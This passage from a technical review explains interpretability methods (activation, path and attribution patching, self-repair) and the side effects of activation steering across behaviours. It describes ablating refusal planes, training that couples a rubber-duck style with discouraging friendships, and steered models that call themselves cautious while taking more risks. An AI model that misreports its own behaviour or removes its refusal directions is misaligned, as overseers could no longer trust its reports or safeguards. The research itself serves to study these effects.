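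Heimersheim and Nanda also give a made-up example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a higher logit for "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, destroying either word's starting vector, the head's output or the neuron's output breaks the completion. When they are restored one at a time, only the neuron's output brings the completion back, because its saved value already reflects everything the model computed before it, including the head's work.

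Adding a steering vector tests whether the vector is sufficient to produce a behavior. If adding a refusal vector makes a model refuse, the vector can cause refusal, but the model may normally refuse through a different mechanism. Ablating the vector's direction from the activations tests whether the model's refusals depend on it.

### How the corruption and the metric change the map

Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, as the Italian version of the Colosseum sentence showed. The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared replacing the key word with a similar one, as in the Colosseum example, with adding random noise to the key word's starting vector. They tested both methods on GPT-2-XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring several neighbouring MLPs at once. Noise produced a clear peak around layer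 16, which an earlier study had taken as evidence about where the model processes facts. With word replacement, the peak barely stood out. Across the tests, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise not only removes the fact but also disrupts the model's normal workings. They found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification ("When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to"). A few attention heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. On clean prompts, they gave that name an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing one name with the other kept this pattern but swapped the names' roles, while noise left the heads' attention split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that control the name movers recovered the whole logit gap after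 replacement (a score of 1.04), but only about half after noise (0.49).

The results also depend on which word is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but found all three with almost every version of the method when they corrupted the first mention of each name.

The choice of metric can also change which components appear to matter. Probabilities respond unevenly to changes in the logits. In a model with two possible tokens, raising the logit difference $g$ from −1 to 1 increases the probability of "Paris" from 0.27 to 0.73, but raising it from 4 to 6 increases the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998. Measuring probability can also hide a component that works against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the correct name had an average probability of just 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower that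 average by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant −0.027 or lower. They missed one harmful head because its effect was only −0.022, but detected it when they measured the logit difference instead.

The logit difference can also mislead because it can rise when a patch only damages the model. Suppose the damage is so bad that both cities get the same logit. Then $g$ rises from −1.8 to 0, which gives a recovery score of 0.45 although the patch has recovered nothing about the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust the logit difference most, but recommend checking the two logits separately and comparing several metrics.

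### Path patching

An ordinary patch can affect every later component, so it doesn't show which path the effect took. Suppose patching head A changes both the output and head B. A may act only through B, or it may act on the output directly while B amplifies the result, and the patch can get the same score in either case.

Path patching tells them apart by letting the change through on some routes only. *Interpretability in the Wild*, the study that identified the name movers, used the following procedure to measure the effect of a head $h$ on a later component $r$:

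1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with $h$ set to its value from the second prompt and all other heads held at their original values. Record what $r$ receives or computes.
3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only $r$ to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) lets the MLPs respond to the change in step 2. The "direct" effect it measures therefore excludes routes through other attention heads but still includes routes through MLPs.

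In the Nobel example, path patching can test whether "Peace" affects the completion through the head, the neuron, or both. Restoring only two paths, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, brings back the completion. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops path patching into a general formalism for stating and testing claims about where a behaviour is located.

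### Attribution patching and when it fails

Patching each connection separately is slow because each one needs its own run, and GPT-2 small alone has around 10,000 connections between its heads, MLPs and residual stream (*Beyond Patching*, 2026). The numbers are far larger for single neurons. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.7 billion neuron activations when the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla reads a 1,024-token prompt.

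Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. It replaces the patched run with a linear prediction, like the one Zhang used to choose sites for steering. If $m$ is the metric, the estimated effect of putting the corrupted activation into the clean run is

$$(h_{\text{corrupted}} - h_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla m(h_{\text{clean}})$$

The gradient $\nabla m$ is the metric's one-row Jacobian. For any number of components, computing the estimate takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

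The linear estimate is reliable only if the metric's slope stays about the same between the clean activation and the corrupted one. It fails badly when the clean activation lies where the metric is nearly flat and the corrupted one lies outside that region, as often happens with attention. When only one token's score varies, the attention weight on that token is a sigmoid of the score. Suppose the score is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run. The weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a drop of 0.995. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the estimated drop is $12 \times 0.0025 = 0.03$, which would make a component with a decisive effect look almost irrelevant.

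Cancellation can cause a similar error. Suppose a component raises the metric by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, it becomes −4.95, and the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues correct the first error by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate only for the computation after them. This takes less compute than two extra runs. They correct the second by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, which breaks up the cancellation, and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. In Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most influential components with less compute than the other approximations they tested, and the corrections reduced the compute further in many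 cases.

Patching the top-ranked components and measuring their actual effects easily catches overestimates. Underestimates are more dangerous because nobody checks the components at the bottom of the list. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component they missed. The limit relies on statistical assumptions, including that the components' effects roughly add up.

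Other corrections use more information about the path between the two activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a version that averages gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. In the attention example, averaging the slope over the whole range of scores would give the right answer. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order correction to account for curvature. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) actually patches a few components and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the other estimates. It also warns that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee an accurate prediction for several edited together.

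### Influence patterns in BERT

So far, "influence pattern" has meant a record of everything an intervention changes. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave the term a narrower, technical meaning in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*. They studied how an input word's influence reaches the output of BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words.

A pattern $\pi$ is a sequence of points in the network, from an input word to the output. It stands for all paths that pass through those points in order. Its influence is the product of the rates at which each point responds to the one before:

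$$I(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_i \frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial \pi_{i-1}}\right]$$

The average, $\mathbb{E}$, runs over inputs on the straight line from an uninformative starting vector to the word's vector. Averaging makes the result less dependent on the slope at any single point.

Suppose a word reaches the output through two points, $a$ and $b$. Raising the word's input by 1 raises $a$ by 2 and $b$ by 1. Each unit of $a$ raises the output by 3, and each unit of $b$ lowers it by 4. The pattern through $a$ therefore has an influence of $2 \times 3 = 6$, and the pattern through $b$ has an influence of $1 \times (-4) = -4$. The word's total influence is their sum, 2, so we can't tell from the total alone that the word has two larger, opposing effects.

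BERT has more than 100 billion paths for a typical sentence once attention heads are included, which is too many to check one by one, so Lu, Wang and colleagues build each pattern greedily. They choose the token position in each layer that gives the pattern the most influence, then decide whether influence passes between layers through a particular attention head or the skip connection, which carries the existing vector forward unchanged.

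Skip connections made up 75.4% of the points chosen at this finer level. When BERT had to choose between "is" and "are", information about whether the subject was singular often stayed at the subject's position until the last layer, where an attention head moved it to the blank. Studying attention alone would miss most of that route. Fewer than two in a million paths carried 14% to 21% of the total positive influence on the grammar tasks.

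The patterns also showed that BERT sometimes got the right answer for questionable reasons. In some sentences with a singular subject, the verbs "love" and "hate" acted like singular nouns and pushed BERT towards the correct "is". The verb "like" had a weaker effect, and accuracy was 82% for sentences with "like", compared with 99% for "hate" and 100% for "love".

Lu, Wang and colleagues tested the patterns of helpful words by keeping only the token vectors on them and setting the rest to zero. BERT still chose the right verb 96% to 100% of the time, compared with 55% to 60% when they kept random vectors. On a test of pronoun gender, however, BERT scored 99% with only the vectors on the patterns and 73% with all its vectors. The search had looked for patterns that favour the correct answer in each sentence, so removing the other vectors could correct BERT's mistakes. The test therefore shows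 that these patterns are sufficient for a right answer, but not that they reproduce what BERT normally does. The greedy search can also miss the most influential pattern, and it allows only one position per layer even when information is spread over several.

### Self-repair

Removing an earlier component can change how later layers behave. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found this in a 7-billion-parameter language model by measuring each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes after ablating the layer, including any effects through later layers.

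McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablation should also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than usual. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. This compensation is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. It is only partial, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70%.

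Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the part of the lost direct effect that doesn't show up in the output. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Measuring only the change in output would underestimate the head's direct contribution by 60%.

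Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied so much between tokens that no fixed correction would work. For some tokens, the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

Some of this compensation needs no backup component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a scale $S$ that is proportional to its length (after centring, in models that use LayerNorm). Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. If the head's direct effect changes by $\Delta d$, the correct token's logit $z$ changes by

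$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the scale falls so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale makes up for more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30% of self-repair. The effect also depends on the kind of ablation. In one head they examined closely, setting the output to zero reduced the scale on every token they checked, while substituting an output from unrelated text reduced it on 91%.

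Other compensation does come from particular heads, and testing heads one at a time tends to miss them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when the name movers fail. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Ranking them by how much each head's importance grew after removal of the three main name movers raised the figure to 94%.

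*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions how much such results reflect repair. It treats an ablation as one point on a scale of doses. Setting a component to zero or to its average changes its contribution by an amount that depends on the prompt, so the experimenter doesn't control the dose. Comparing two components by ablating them can therefore have the same problem as comparing two steering vectors at different strengths.

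These experiments mostly removed components, and later layers may respond differently to an added steering vector. Still, if a model has several ways to produce a behaviour, suppressing one may have little effect on the text. This could be another reason activation capping helped only when Lu, Gallagher and colleagues applied it at several layers.

### Neuron effects that do not add up

A map of each component's separate effect can be correct and still fail to predict what happens when several components are edited together. Hewitt's specially trained steering vectors have already shown this for whole directions. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with small sets of neurons. In that paper, a "neuron" is a single number in an attention head's output, unlike the MLP neurons discussed earlier.

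A network that computes $x^2$ shows why the combined effect of two edits can differ from the sum of their separate effects. It copies $x$ to two places and multiplies the copies. When $x = 3$, the output is 9. Adding 1 before the copying gives $4 \times 4 = 16$, an increase of 7. Adding 1 to just one of the copies gives $4 \times 3 = 12$, an increase of 3. Making both edits gives $5 \times 4 = 20$, an increase of 11 rather than $7 + 3 = 10$. The extra 1 comes from multiplying the two edits together. Linear estimates from the original network predict an increase of only $6 + 3 = 9$. Making the second edit first and then recomputing the gradient raises the prediction to 10, because the new gradient includes the interaction.

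Transformers contain many such products, since attention multiplies the information it moves by attention weights. Ernst and colleagues tested English-to-French translation in Llama 3.2 3B by editing neurons from among the 16 with the highest predicted effects. Editing some of these neurons lowered the correct answer's logit, the opposite of the prediction. For others, the effect changed unevenly as the edit grew stronger. In pairs of neurons from different layers, the two neurons often had different best edit strengths.

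Their method, DSI, starts with the neurons that look best on a linear estimate and then repeatedly adjusts which neurons to edit and how strongly, recomputing the effects at each step. They tested it on 12 simple tasks. In half of them the model has to produce a new word, such as a country's capital, and in the other half it has to pick a word from the prompt, such as the only fruit in a list. The table gives average accuracy when editing 64 neurons, less than 0.1% of those available:

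| Model | New word: linear estimate | New word: DSI | Word from prompt: linear estimate | Word from prompt: DSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 89% | 73% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 87% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 86% | 74% | 96% |

The gap probably overstates the importance of interactions. The linear version scales all its edits by one shared factor, while DSI fits a separate strength for each neuron, so some of the improvement may come from that extra flexibility. Comparing DSI with a version that fitted separate strengths but ignored interactions would show how much of the improvement comes from interactions.

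Zhang and Nanda found a similar effect for whole MLPs. Restoring several neighbouring layers together usually produced a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of their separate effects. This may be because patching the layers together stops corrupted information from re-entering between them. Whatever the reason, anyone planning to edit several places at once has to test those edits together.

### When the edges of a circuit leak

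Researchers often summarise the results of patching as a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for a behaviour. If the circuit were complete, editing anything outside it should leave the behaviour alone. A toy experiment tested this on a very small network with several candidate circuits. The two best candidates, numbers 34 and 44, matched the full network equally well on ordinary, noisy and unusual inputs, so the experimenters edited activations to tell them apart:

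| Place of the edit | Ordinary values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | Number 34 predicted the full network's response slightly better | Most candidates predicted the response well |
| Outside the circuit | The behaviour changed little | Every candidate failed |

The good predictions for extreme values inside the circuit are weak evidence. The network's neurons level off at high and low values, so a very large edit probably pushed the full network and the candidates into the same flat region, where almost any candidate would look right.

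Neurons outside the circuit seemed irrelevant to the behaviour when set to ordinary values, but setting them to extreme values changed it. Excluding them from the circuit was therefore justified only for the range of values that the network normally produces.

One tiny network can't show how often this happens in language models, but steering can create the same conditions. A strong vector may push activations well beyond their usual values, and components that patching had ruled out may then affect the output. Patching with natural activations would not reveal this, so the map has to be checked at the strengths the intervention will use.

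## Measuring the influence on other behaviours

A patching experiment usually measures how an edit changes one outcome, such as the difference between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". But a steered model writes whole answers, and a vector meant to make them shorter may also make them less careful. A cross-effect is a change in one behaviour caused by steering another.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured cross-effects among 67 behaviours in three open models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours include showing empathy, using analogies, adding security checks to code and detecting harmful intent.

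### The cross-effect matrix

For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues built a steering vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. Some vectors did not reliably change the behaviour they were built for, which left 52 working vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. The behaviours without a working vector stayed in the study as targets, because steering another behaviour might still change them.

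The procedure for one vector was as follows:

1. Find the widest range of strengths at which the text stays sound. Perplexity may rise by at most 20%, and the text must not become too repetitive.
2. Take 96 prompts from six kinds of situation, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests. Generate four answers to each prompt at each of five evenly spaced strengths.
3. Have another language model, Gemma-4-31B, score every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly all of them on a scale from 1 to 4.
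4. For each prompt and behaviour, fit a straight line to the scores as the strength rises.

Let $\beta_{ijp}$ be the slope of that line for vector $i$, behaviour $j$ and prompt $p$, and let $w_i$ be the width of the vector's range of strengths. Then

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{p=1}^{96} \beta_{ijp}, \qquad \Delta_{ij} = w_i\, M_{ij}$$

The numbers $M_{ij}$ form the cross-effect matrix, with a row for each vector and a column for each behaviour. $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in score from one end of the range of strengths to the other. Suppose the strengths run from −0.02 to 0.02 and the average score for initiative rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.4. Then the slope is 10, the width of the range is 0.04, and $\Delta$ is 0.4.

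Ong and colleagues express strength as a fraction of the typical activation length at the layer. The largest usable strength was between 0.008 and 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B and between 0.3 and 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. A distance limit expressed as a fraction of activation length therefore doesn't carry over from one model to another, and Ong and colleagues compare effect sizes only within a model.

Gemma-3-4B has 3,432 pairs of a steering vector and a behaviour other than its target, so testing each at the 5% level would flag about 172 by chance even if steering had no side effects. Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold so that, on average, at most 5% of the flagged pairs are false positives. They still found 1,124 significant pairs, of which about 56 may be false positives.

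A random-direction control tests whether any push of this size would have the same effect. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. However, this control covered only six of the matrix's thousands of entries, with one sample each, so it is weak evidence about the matrix as a whole. Repeating the whole measurement on separate halves of the prompts gives better evidence that the effects are real. The two resulting matrices ranked the entries similarly, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

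### How far the side effects reach

Cross-effects were significant in 33% of pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. On average, a vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering for clear explanations of policy made the model give more unrequested suggestions.

One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. It approximates each entry by the product $a_i b_j$, where $a_i$ is a single number for the vector and $b_j$ a single number for the behaviour. Initiative, giving examples and building up an explanation in steps are at one end of the pattern, and punchy and minimal answers are at the other. Many vectors therefore make the model's answers either elaborate or terse, whatever their label.

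The pattern remained just as dominant when Ong and colleagues removed the judge's usual response to length from the scores, so any preference the judge has for long answers doesn't explain it. Overlap between the behaviours' definitions can't account for it either, because the strongest pattern among the same 67 scores explained only 9% to 10% of the variance in unsteered answers. In nearly half of the significant pairs, though, something other than this pattern accounts for most of the effect.

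How *large* a cross-effect is depends mainly on the behaviour that changes. Knowing only the target explained 34% to 49% of the variation in size, while knowing only the steering vector explained 5% to 15%. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, found something similar with established safety tests. They steered three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, using five methods, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. Their score for side effects, called entanglement, is

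$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n} \left(y'_d - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the results on dataset $d$ before and after steering, and the sum covers the $n$ datasets outside the steered category. If one result rises by 10 points, one stays the same and one falls by 20, entanglement is about 12.9 points. Improvements count as much as damage, so the score measures how much else changed, not how much got worse.

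Whichever behaviour Siu and colleagues steered, social behaviours such as sycophancy and moral and political judgments changed most, by more than 10 points in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5 in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2 points. These figures exclude settings that changed predictions on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence above 0.1. Without that filter, entanglement (the change in behaviours that were not the target) often more than doubled. Conditional steering reduced entanglement when the target was refusal, but it worked poorly for bias because the bias questions resembled ordinary instructions, so the condition for steering was met too often.

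The direction of a side effect is harder to generalise about. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Even in one model, two vectors for the same goal can have opposite side effects. Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to invent fewer facts when answering from memory. A vector built from principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) also reduced answers that contradict a supplied text, while one built by contrastive activation addition increased them. A side effect measured for one vector in one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, and a table of effects for "the honesty vector" would be misleading.

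### Why similar vectors do not predict side effects

The cosine similarity between two steering vectors cannot predict both side effects when steering A changes B differently from how steering B changes A. Cosine similarity is symmetric, meaning that $\cos(v_A, v_B) = \cos(v_B, v_A)$, so any forecast based on it alone must give both effects the same value. Suppose steering A raises B by 0.3 points, and steering B lowers A by 0.3. Any nonzero forecast has the wrong sign for one of the effects, and the best compromise, zero, misses both by 0.3 points. The same holds for every symmetric score.

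Ong and colleagues found opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both effects were significant. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering the model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Nearly all the opposite-signed pairs also passed a stricter test that required both signs to hold.

Across the whole matrix, plain cosine similarity explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models on behaviours left out of the fit. The best of five variants reached 23%, but which variant did best differed between models, so choosing it would require the matrix one wants to predict. Cosine similarity is symmetric, but that accounts for only part of its poor fit. By Ong and colleagues' figures, the part of the matrix that no symmetric score can match makes up 35% to 41% of its squared entries, so a perfect symmetric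 score could still capture about 60%, far more than cosine similarity does.

A low cosine between a vector and the refusal direction is no evidence that the vector is safe, though researchers sometimes treat it as reassuring. *Forecasting Side Effects* cites *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) among the works that rely on such comparisons. If this check worked, vectors pointing more towards refusal would raise refusal more. Ong and colleagues instead found correlations of −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, with margins of error that rule out anything above 0.19.

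A single direction may be too crude a description of a behaviour. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) instead described each behaviour by two directions, which define a plane in activation space. They studied five kinds of refusal, such as refusing harmful, copyright-infringing or sexual requests. For each request, they took the difference between the model's activations when it was told to comply and when it was told to refuse, then used the directions in which these differences varied most.

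If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are matrices whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 spanning the two planes, their overlap is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|B_1^{\top} B_2\right\|_F^2$$

where the double bars with an $F$ mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Identical planes score 1, and completely perpendicular ones score 0. In three dimensions, a floor and a wall share one direction and are perpendicular otherwise, so they score 0.5.

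Sharma and colleagues then removed one category's plane from the activations and measured how much the model's preference for "refuse" over "comply" changed, both on that category and on the others. In Llama-3-8B, the preference changed by 4.06 units of log-probability on the same category and by 3.71 on the others. Removing random planes had effects 147 to 319 times smaller across three models, which is a much stronger control than Ong and colleagues' six entries.

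These effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the plane for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of sexual and harmful ones, but removing the planes for those requests had little effect on refusals of deceptive ones. Overlap, which is symmetric, helped identify pairs that could interact but didn't predict how strongly. Its correlation with effect size was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, and Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern. Effects tended to be larger when the removed plane was close to the directions most correlated with whether the model refused or complied.

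This result is less surprising because Sharma and colleagues removed those decision directions before computing overlap but left them in the planes they used for the intervention. The overlap score therefore excludes a component that the intervention may delete and that could affect every kind of refusal at once. They found similar patterns for sycophancy, but the main experiment concerns five versions of one behaviour rather than five separate ones.

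Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Behavioral Couplings* by creating a link between two behaviours. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about a fictional character, Ducky, who explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The training alone produced neither behaviour. But steering the trained model towards the rubber-duck style made it discourage friendships in up to 70% of its answers, while steering the original model in the same way did not.

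Hahm and colleagues then removed from the steering vector any component along the direction for discouraging friendships. The rate still reached 60%, and for two other fictional characters it reached 70% and 80% after the same removal. These are the highest rates from a sweep over layers and strengths, and many settings had no such effect. Still, the results show that making two vectors perpendicular does not separate the behaviours. Later layers can turn a change along one direction into a change along another.

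### Forecasting from unsteered runs

Ong and colleagues try to account for those later layers in their forecast. They use the steering vector to describe the intervention and a probe to recognise the other behaviour in later layers. They estimate the probe and its link to the steering vector using between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model, compared with about 128,000 steered answers for the full matrix.

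First they recorded activations at the layer where steering would act and at another layer four or five layers later. They fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. They also fitted a linear probe $r_j$ for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the later activation. The forecast for the effect of vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

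A small example shows how this can give opposite signs. Let

$$v_A = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad v_B = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.4\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and let the probes for A and B read the first and second coordinates. Steering A gives $W v_A = (1, 0.5)$, so the forecast for B is 0.5. Steering B gives $W v_B = (-0.4, 1)$, so the forecast for A is −0.4. The two steering vectors have a cosine of 0, which would suggest no side effects in either direction.

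$W$ plays the same role as a Jacobian between the two layers, but it comes from correlations in ordinary text. It may therefore link activations that tend to occur together even if pushing one would not change the other.

To test the forecast, Ong and colleagues left out each behaviour in turn and predicted its side effects. They tested only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect well in unsteered text. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast had the right sign for 68%, 78% and 71% in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

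Plain cosine similarity did about as well on the pairs it flagged itself, scoring 66%, 75% and 67% in an appendix, and the differences from the forecast are within the margin of error. Cosine can do well on these pairs despite its poor record on the whole matrix because most pairs with two significant effects have matching signs, and the pairs with the largest cosines are the easiest cases for it. The forecast has clearer advantages in ranking all the side effects of a new vector, where its average rank correlation was 0.35 to 0.39 against 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine, and in covering behaviours that have no working steering vector.

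The forecast is poor at predicting the size of the effects. Of the five behaviours it ranked highest for each vector, only 25% to 34% were among those the vector actually changed most. Picking the behaviours that other vectors had changed most gave 42% to 54%, though that requires a matrix of measured effects. The tenth of pairs that the forecast flagged contained only about a fifth of the largest effects. Flagging half of all pairs raised this share to between 62% and 69%, but a list that long saves much less testing.

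The probes seem to be the main weakness. Ong and colleagues also ran the real interventions and applied the same probes to the resulting activations, which removes any error in $W$. The rank correlation for new vectors stayed between 0.33 and 0.45. Like LiSeCo's probes, these were trained only on natural activations and may be inaccurate on steered ones. Refitting them to data from steered runs raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.70. For now, the forecast can be used to choose which vectors to test first, but not to approve a vector for use.

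### What a model reports and what it does

A single entry in a list of behaviours can also cover things that steering may affect differently. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's account of its own risk-taking and its actual choices change together under steering. They applied the same vector at the same layers and dose while the model answered personality and risk questionnaires, and while it chose how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon. In the card and balloon tasks, going further could bring a larger reward or a loss.

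They built vectors in nine ways and tested them in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To judge the effects, they compared each one with the spread of effects from random directions and counted it only if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations. The table gives the median effect in those units:

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
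| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks | 6.2 | 6.9 and 33.4 (two questionnaires) |

Vectors from descriptions and personality profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 tests of self-reports and in none of 40 tests of choices. Raising the dose up to eightfold didn't change this. Vectors from the model's own choices showed the opposite pattern.

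Only the vectors from instructions seemed to affect both, and most of their effect on choices came from surface cues. An instruction such as "flip as many cards as possible" is about large quantities as well as risk. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed directions for quantities and other surface cues from these vectors, 32% of the effect on choices remained. The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect after the same removal, but a vector from one task kept only 7% of its effect when applied to the other. None of the nine methods found a general direction for risk-taking.

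Adding together a vector that shifts a model's choices and one that shifts its self-reports could move both towards more risk. Reversing the self-report vector made reported and actual risk move in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A steered model can therefore describe itself as cautious while taking more risks, so asking it is not a reliable way to check for this side effect.

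The vectors for choices and for self-reports were nearly perpendicular, but comparing vectors by cosine where they enter the network can miss a shared dependence on later computation, as in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. In a later part of the experiment, removing another method's directions from the self-report vectors left 72% to 76% of their effect, while removing the same directions from the activations at every layer left only 32% to 38%. However, removing directions at every layer may also disrupt the model's ability to answer at all.

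### What an LLM judge can miss

Kocielnik and colleagues read the results directly from the probabilities of the possible answers. That works for questionnaires and simple games, but open-ended text has to be evaluated, and most steering studies use another language model to do it. *MetaSteer* (2026) warns that researchers have not sufficiently established how reliable such judges are for steering.

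Model judges can be very reliable for clear-cut behaviours. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), GPT-4o and a human agreed on whether an answer was a refusal in 248 of 250 cases. But the choice of scorer can still matter. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compared a judge with a search for explicit refusal phrases on 28,400 answers to harmless requests. The judge counted 46.3% as refusals, and the phrase search 34.4%. If steering changed the wording of refusals, a side effect of ten percentage points could disappear or double with a different scorer.

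The judge's reliability is a bigger concern for subtler behaviours. Ong and colleagues checked their judge against a second one from another model family, and the two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.93. They also had a person rate 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. This person was one of the researchers and worked from ratings drafted by a language model, which should, if anything, have favoured agreement with the judge. Only four behaviours reached the required correlation of 0.70 between the person's ratings and the judge's: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for novices and the use of analogies. The lowest correlation was 0.30.

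Initiative and giving examples, which help define the main pattern in the matrix, were among the behaviours that fell short. The pattern is probably real in some form, since vectors that rank high on it also lengthen answers. But it is uncertain whether people would call the change "initiative". High agreement between two judges doesn't settle this, because both read the same definitions and may misapply them in the same way.

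A judge also scores only what the experimenter gives it. Siu and colleagues generated just 64 tokens per answer, so their judge could count an answer as compliance even if the model would have declined later. Ong and colleagues' judge reads full answers, but it scores only the 67 behaviours on its list and no actions outside the text. If a vector changed how cautious a model sounds without changing its choices, as the personality vectors did, the matrix could record a gain in caution that would not appear in the model's real decisions.

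## Bounding the change in the model's output

Testing a steered model on 67 behaviours doesn't show how steering affects other behaviours. A limit on the change in the output would cover all of them, because a model whose next-token probabilities barely change can't behave very differently at that token. The guarantees of LiSeCo and BarrierSteer cover activations rather than the output, and Zhang's certificate covers only the prompts tested. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi et al.) derives a formula for the largest steering strength that keeps the KL divergence below a chosen limit.

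### From a KL limit to a steering strength

The first step is to bound the divergence by the change in the logits. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the logits before and after the edit, and let $\Delta = z' - z$. With $g(z) = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, the log-probability of token $i$ is $z_i - g(z)$, and the KL divergence becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P') = g(z') - g(z) - \sum_i P_i \Delta_i$$

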